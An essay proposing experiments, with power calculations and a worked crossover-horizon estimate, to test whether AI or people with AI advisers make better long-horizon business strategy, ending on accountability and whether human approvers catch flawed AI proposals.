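Evidence from real workplaces mostly shows how often people take part, not whether they improve the result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of the company's research but people remained involved. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes staff handed over completely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed a person to steer or contribute.

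This figure counts the correction of a typing error and the redesign of a training system as one change each, and tests can often check either within hours, so it doesn't measure decision horizons. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the person's contribution. Even if AI agents handled 95% of code changes alone next year, people could still be making every decision about what the lab should build.

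The article's more relevant finding is that people were still central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. That assessment relies on a survey of 12 senior staff, and opinions at the lab may have changed since. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress. But AI can speed up research a great deal without choosing its direction.

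*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly from tests of AI capabilities, may not reflect how much work AI has taken over in practice. A company could log who proposed each long-horizon decision, who made it, and when the company expected to know whether it was right.

### An experiment in a simulated company

A company simulation can separate strategy from its execution. Strategy here means deciding which products to develop, how much to invest and how much risk to take. Execution means setting prices, ordering stock and scheduling staff within those limits. Researchers would run four kinds of firm:

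| | AI executes | People with AI tools execute |
|---|---|---|
| **A person with an AI adviser sets strategy** | Barak and Edelman's human-led firm | An ordinary firm with AI tools |
| **AI sets strategy** | Barak and Edelman's all-AI firm | A firm like Andon Labs' shop, with an AI manager and human staff |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of changing the strategist, and comparing the columns shows the effect of changing the executor. RetailBench has already separated planning from daily work within a single AI agent, but in this design the strategist can also be a person. The human strategist should give the executor written instructions. If the firm does badly, researchers can give the same instructions to a skilled human executor to see whether the plan was poor or the AI system misunderstood it.

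The review interval, which is how long the executor works before the strategist may change the plan, could be a week, three months or a year. Researchers should vary the decision horizon separately. They could build versions of Allen and McDonald's battery simulation in which research pays off after 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 months. Its cost and eventual value should stay the same, because otherwise decisions with longer horizons might be harder only because more money was at stake.

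Half the runs should include an unannounced shock, such as the collapse of a supplier, at a random date.

All the firms need the same records and the same AI model, whether it advises, executes or decides. Costs are harder to equalise, because a human strategist working 20 hours at £100 an hour would cost £2,000, while the AI system might use £50 of computing. Researchers should therefore run one comparison in which each firm pays its own costs, to see which arrangement is better value. They should run another in which the AI strategist may spend the remaining £1,950 on more computing, to see whether that improves its strategy.

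Researchers can also use replays to measure what the person adds. Whenever the human strategist rejects her adviser's suggestion, they can return to that moment, follow the suggestion instead and compare the endings. If she rejects 40 suggestions and the firm ends up an average of £500 better off per rejection, her judgement is helping, even if the all-AI firm earns more overall for some other reason.

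### What each view predicts

The main views of AI and long-horizon decisions lead to different predictions about how the AI strategist will compare with a person who has an AI adviser:

| View | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has diminishing returns | The AI strategist's lead peaks at a middle horizon and then shrinks to almost nothing. | The lead keeps growing up to the longest horizon. |
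| Intelligence helps at every horizon | The AI strategist leads throughout. | The lead disappears at long horizons, although better strategies are still available. |
| Current AI is short-sighted | The AI strategist leads at short horizons and the person at long ones. | The AI strategist does at least as well at the longest horizon. |
| Quick feedback can replace foresight | The horizon matters little with weekly reviews and much more with yearly ones. | The horizon matters just as much with weekly reviews. |
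| People spoil a better adviser's choices | Rejecting the adviser's suggestions lowers profits. | Rejecting them raises profits on average. |

Barak and Edelman hold the first view, and Kosoy's reply to them supports the second. Allen and McDonald's results support the third, at least for models from 2025. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to be more useful for execution than for strategy. If switching to AI added £15,000 in execution and £2,000 in strategy, that would support them, but the reverse would count heavily against them.

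A tie at the longest horizon could mean that the simulated company's future is impossible to predict, or that both strategists are missing something a better one would see. To tell these apart, researchers need a reference player that knows the simulation's rules but not its future random events. If this player does no better than the strategists, the future is too unpredictable for a better strategist to gain an advantage, as Barak and Edelman expect. If it earns twice as much, a more intelligent strategist could still do much better.

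Even then, the experiment wouldn't show how predictable real markets are, because its designers choose how much randomness to include. They should test several levels of randomness and report where the results change. A reader who believes real markets are more chaotic than the simulation could then see how that would affect the results.

### How many runs the experiment needs

A comparison needs about 63 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The design's 120 combinations of strategist, executor, review interval, horizon and shock don't each need 63 runs, because a comparison of AI and human strategists can average over the other four factors. That comparison takes about 126 runs in total.

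The more interesting question is whether the AI strategist's lead differs between short and long horizons. Answering it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error, so detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between them takes four times as many runs, or about 504.

Replays can reduce the number of runs needed. If both strategists face the same simulated world, with the same customers and shocks, luck affects them in similar ways. With a correlation of 0.6 between their results, the basic comparison would need about 26 pairs of runs instead of 63 runs on each side.

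Using the same people repeatedly increases the number of runs needed, because a good manager tends to do well in every run. Suppose each person manages four different companies, and the correlation between any two of a person's results is 0.3. Then 120 runs from 30 people would provide about as much information as 63 independent runs. AI runs are cheaper, but running one model a thousand times still tests only that model.

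Sixty-three runs per side are also too few to show that two strategists are equally good. Even if their averages came out identical, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from −0.35 to +0.35 standard deviations. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 standard deviations takes about 192 runs per side. Barak and Edelman predict a difference close to zero at long horizons, but a small experiment that found no significant difference would provide little support for their view.

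### Estimating the crossover horizon

Suppose the researchers run 63 companies per side at each of five horizons, or 630 in total, and find these differences:

| Decision horizon | AI strategist's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.60 |
| 6 months | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 0.25 |
| 24 months | −0.05 |
| 48 months | −0.15 |

The straight line that fits these results best is

lead = 0.20 − 0.19 × log₂(h / 12)

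where h is the horizon in months. The AI strategist leads by 0.20 at one year and loses 0.19 each time the horizon doubles. The line reaches zero at 12 × 2^(0.20/0.19), or about 25 months, which is the estimated crossover horizon.

Each measured difference has a standard error of about 0.18, so the crossover is quite uncertain. Its 95% interval, which contains every horizon at which the fitted difference could plausibly be zero, runs from 14 to 93 months. The upper end is almost twice the longest horizon tested. Four times as many runs with the same averages would narrow the interval to between 18 and 39 months.

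With the original 630 runs, if the lead fell by less than about 0.11 with each doubling of the horizon, the researchers couldn't rule out that the lead was the same at every horizon. The interval for the crossover would then have no upper limit. They should report that they haven't established a crossover, even though a sloping line always reaches zero somewhere.

A straight line also can't show whether the AI's lead vanishes or reverses. At 48 months the measured lead is −0.15, with an interval from −0.50 to +0.20. Diminishing returns could produce this result, and so could an AI system that makes worse long-term decisions than people. Extra runs at 48 months would help separate these possibilities more than extra runs at three months, where it is already clear who is ahead.

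### Tests in real companies

Real companies can't go back and try the other strategy, but they can randomise. A bakery chain could have an AI system and a manager with AI tools each write down a decision about every proposed branch. When they disagree, the chain would toss a coin to choose which decision to follow. It can't learn who decides better from the cases where they agree.

This would work well for prices, which a chain can change and judge hundreds of times a year, but it would be very slow for leases. If the two agree 80% of the time, the chain needs about 630 lease proposals to get 126 disagreements. At 100 proposals a year, that takes more than six years. The chain must then wait another five to judge the last leases, and by then the AI system in the test would be long out of date.

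The rules of such a trial also have to cover cases where people step in. If a manager stops an AI system's plan because it looks ruinous, the branch should still count as part of the AI group in the analysis. Moving it to the human group, or leaving it out, would make the AI system look safer than it was. The chain should also assign each town as a whole to one group, because two of its branches in the same town might compete for customers.

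A cheaper test of long horizons may already exist. Csaszar and colleagues published their Kickstarter predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. In 2030, someone could check which of the 30 projects delivered their products and became lasting businesses, and compare the results with the original rankings. The test would be imperfect because the rankings were about money raised, but it would give some idea of whether the models' lead lasts for five years.

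### Better decisions and accountability

Both kinds of trial can show whose choices earn more, but neither can settle who should be accountable for a decision. Accountability concerns who has to explain a choice, who can stop it and who suffers if it fails. A board can dismiss a manager and a court can fine her, but neither has a comparable way to hold an AI system responsible.

The introduction to the collection *Can AI Do Strategy?* favours a careful division of work in which AI improves strategy "without supplanting human responsibility". According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the Cambridge researchers behind the simulated car company also stressed that AI can't replace a human chief executive, although their AI system beat the best human players on most measures. Both positions can be reasonable even if AI makes better decisions. The baker, for example, may want to choose for herself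 because the decision affects her savings and her street.

Keeping a person accountable may cost a firm money. If human approval lowered yearly profit by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the standard deviation were £10,000, the firm would lose £1,000 a year. Many owners would pay that to have someone who could stop a disastrous plan.

Requiring a person to approve an AI's plans protects against flawed ones only if the person can recognise them. Researchers can test this by adding flawed proposals to the AI's suggestions. Suppose 20 of 200 proposals contain a serious flaw. A manager who rejects 15 of the flawed proposals and 10 of the sound ones is providing real oversight, while one who approves all 200 is formally accountable but has no influence on the outcome. Repeating the test with different horizons would show how far ahead people can still supervise, which may differ from the horizon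 at which they decide better than AI.
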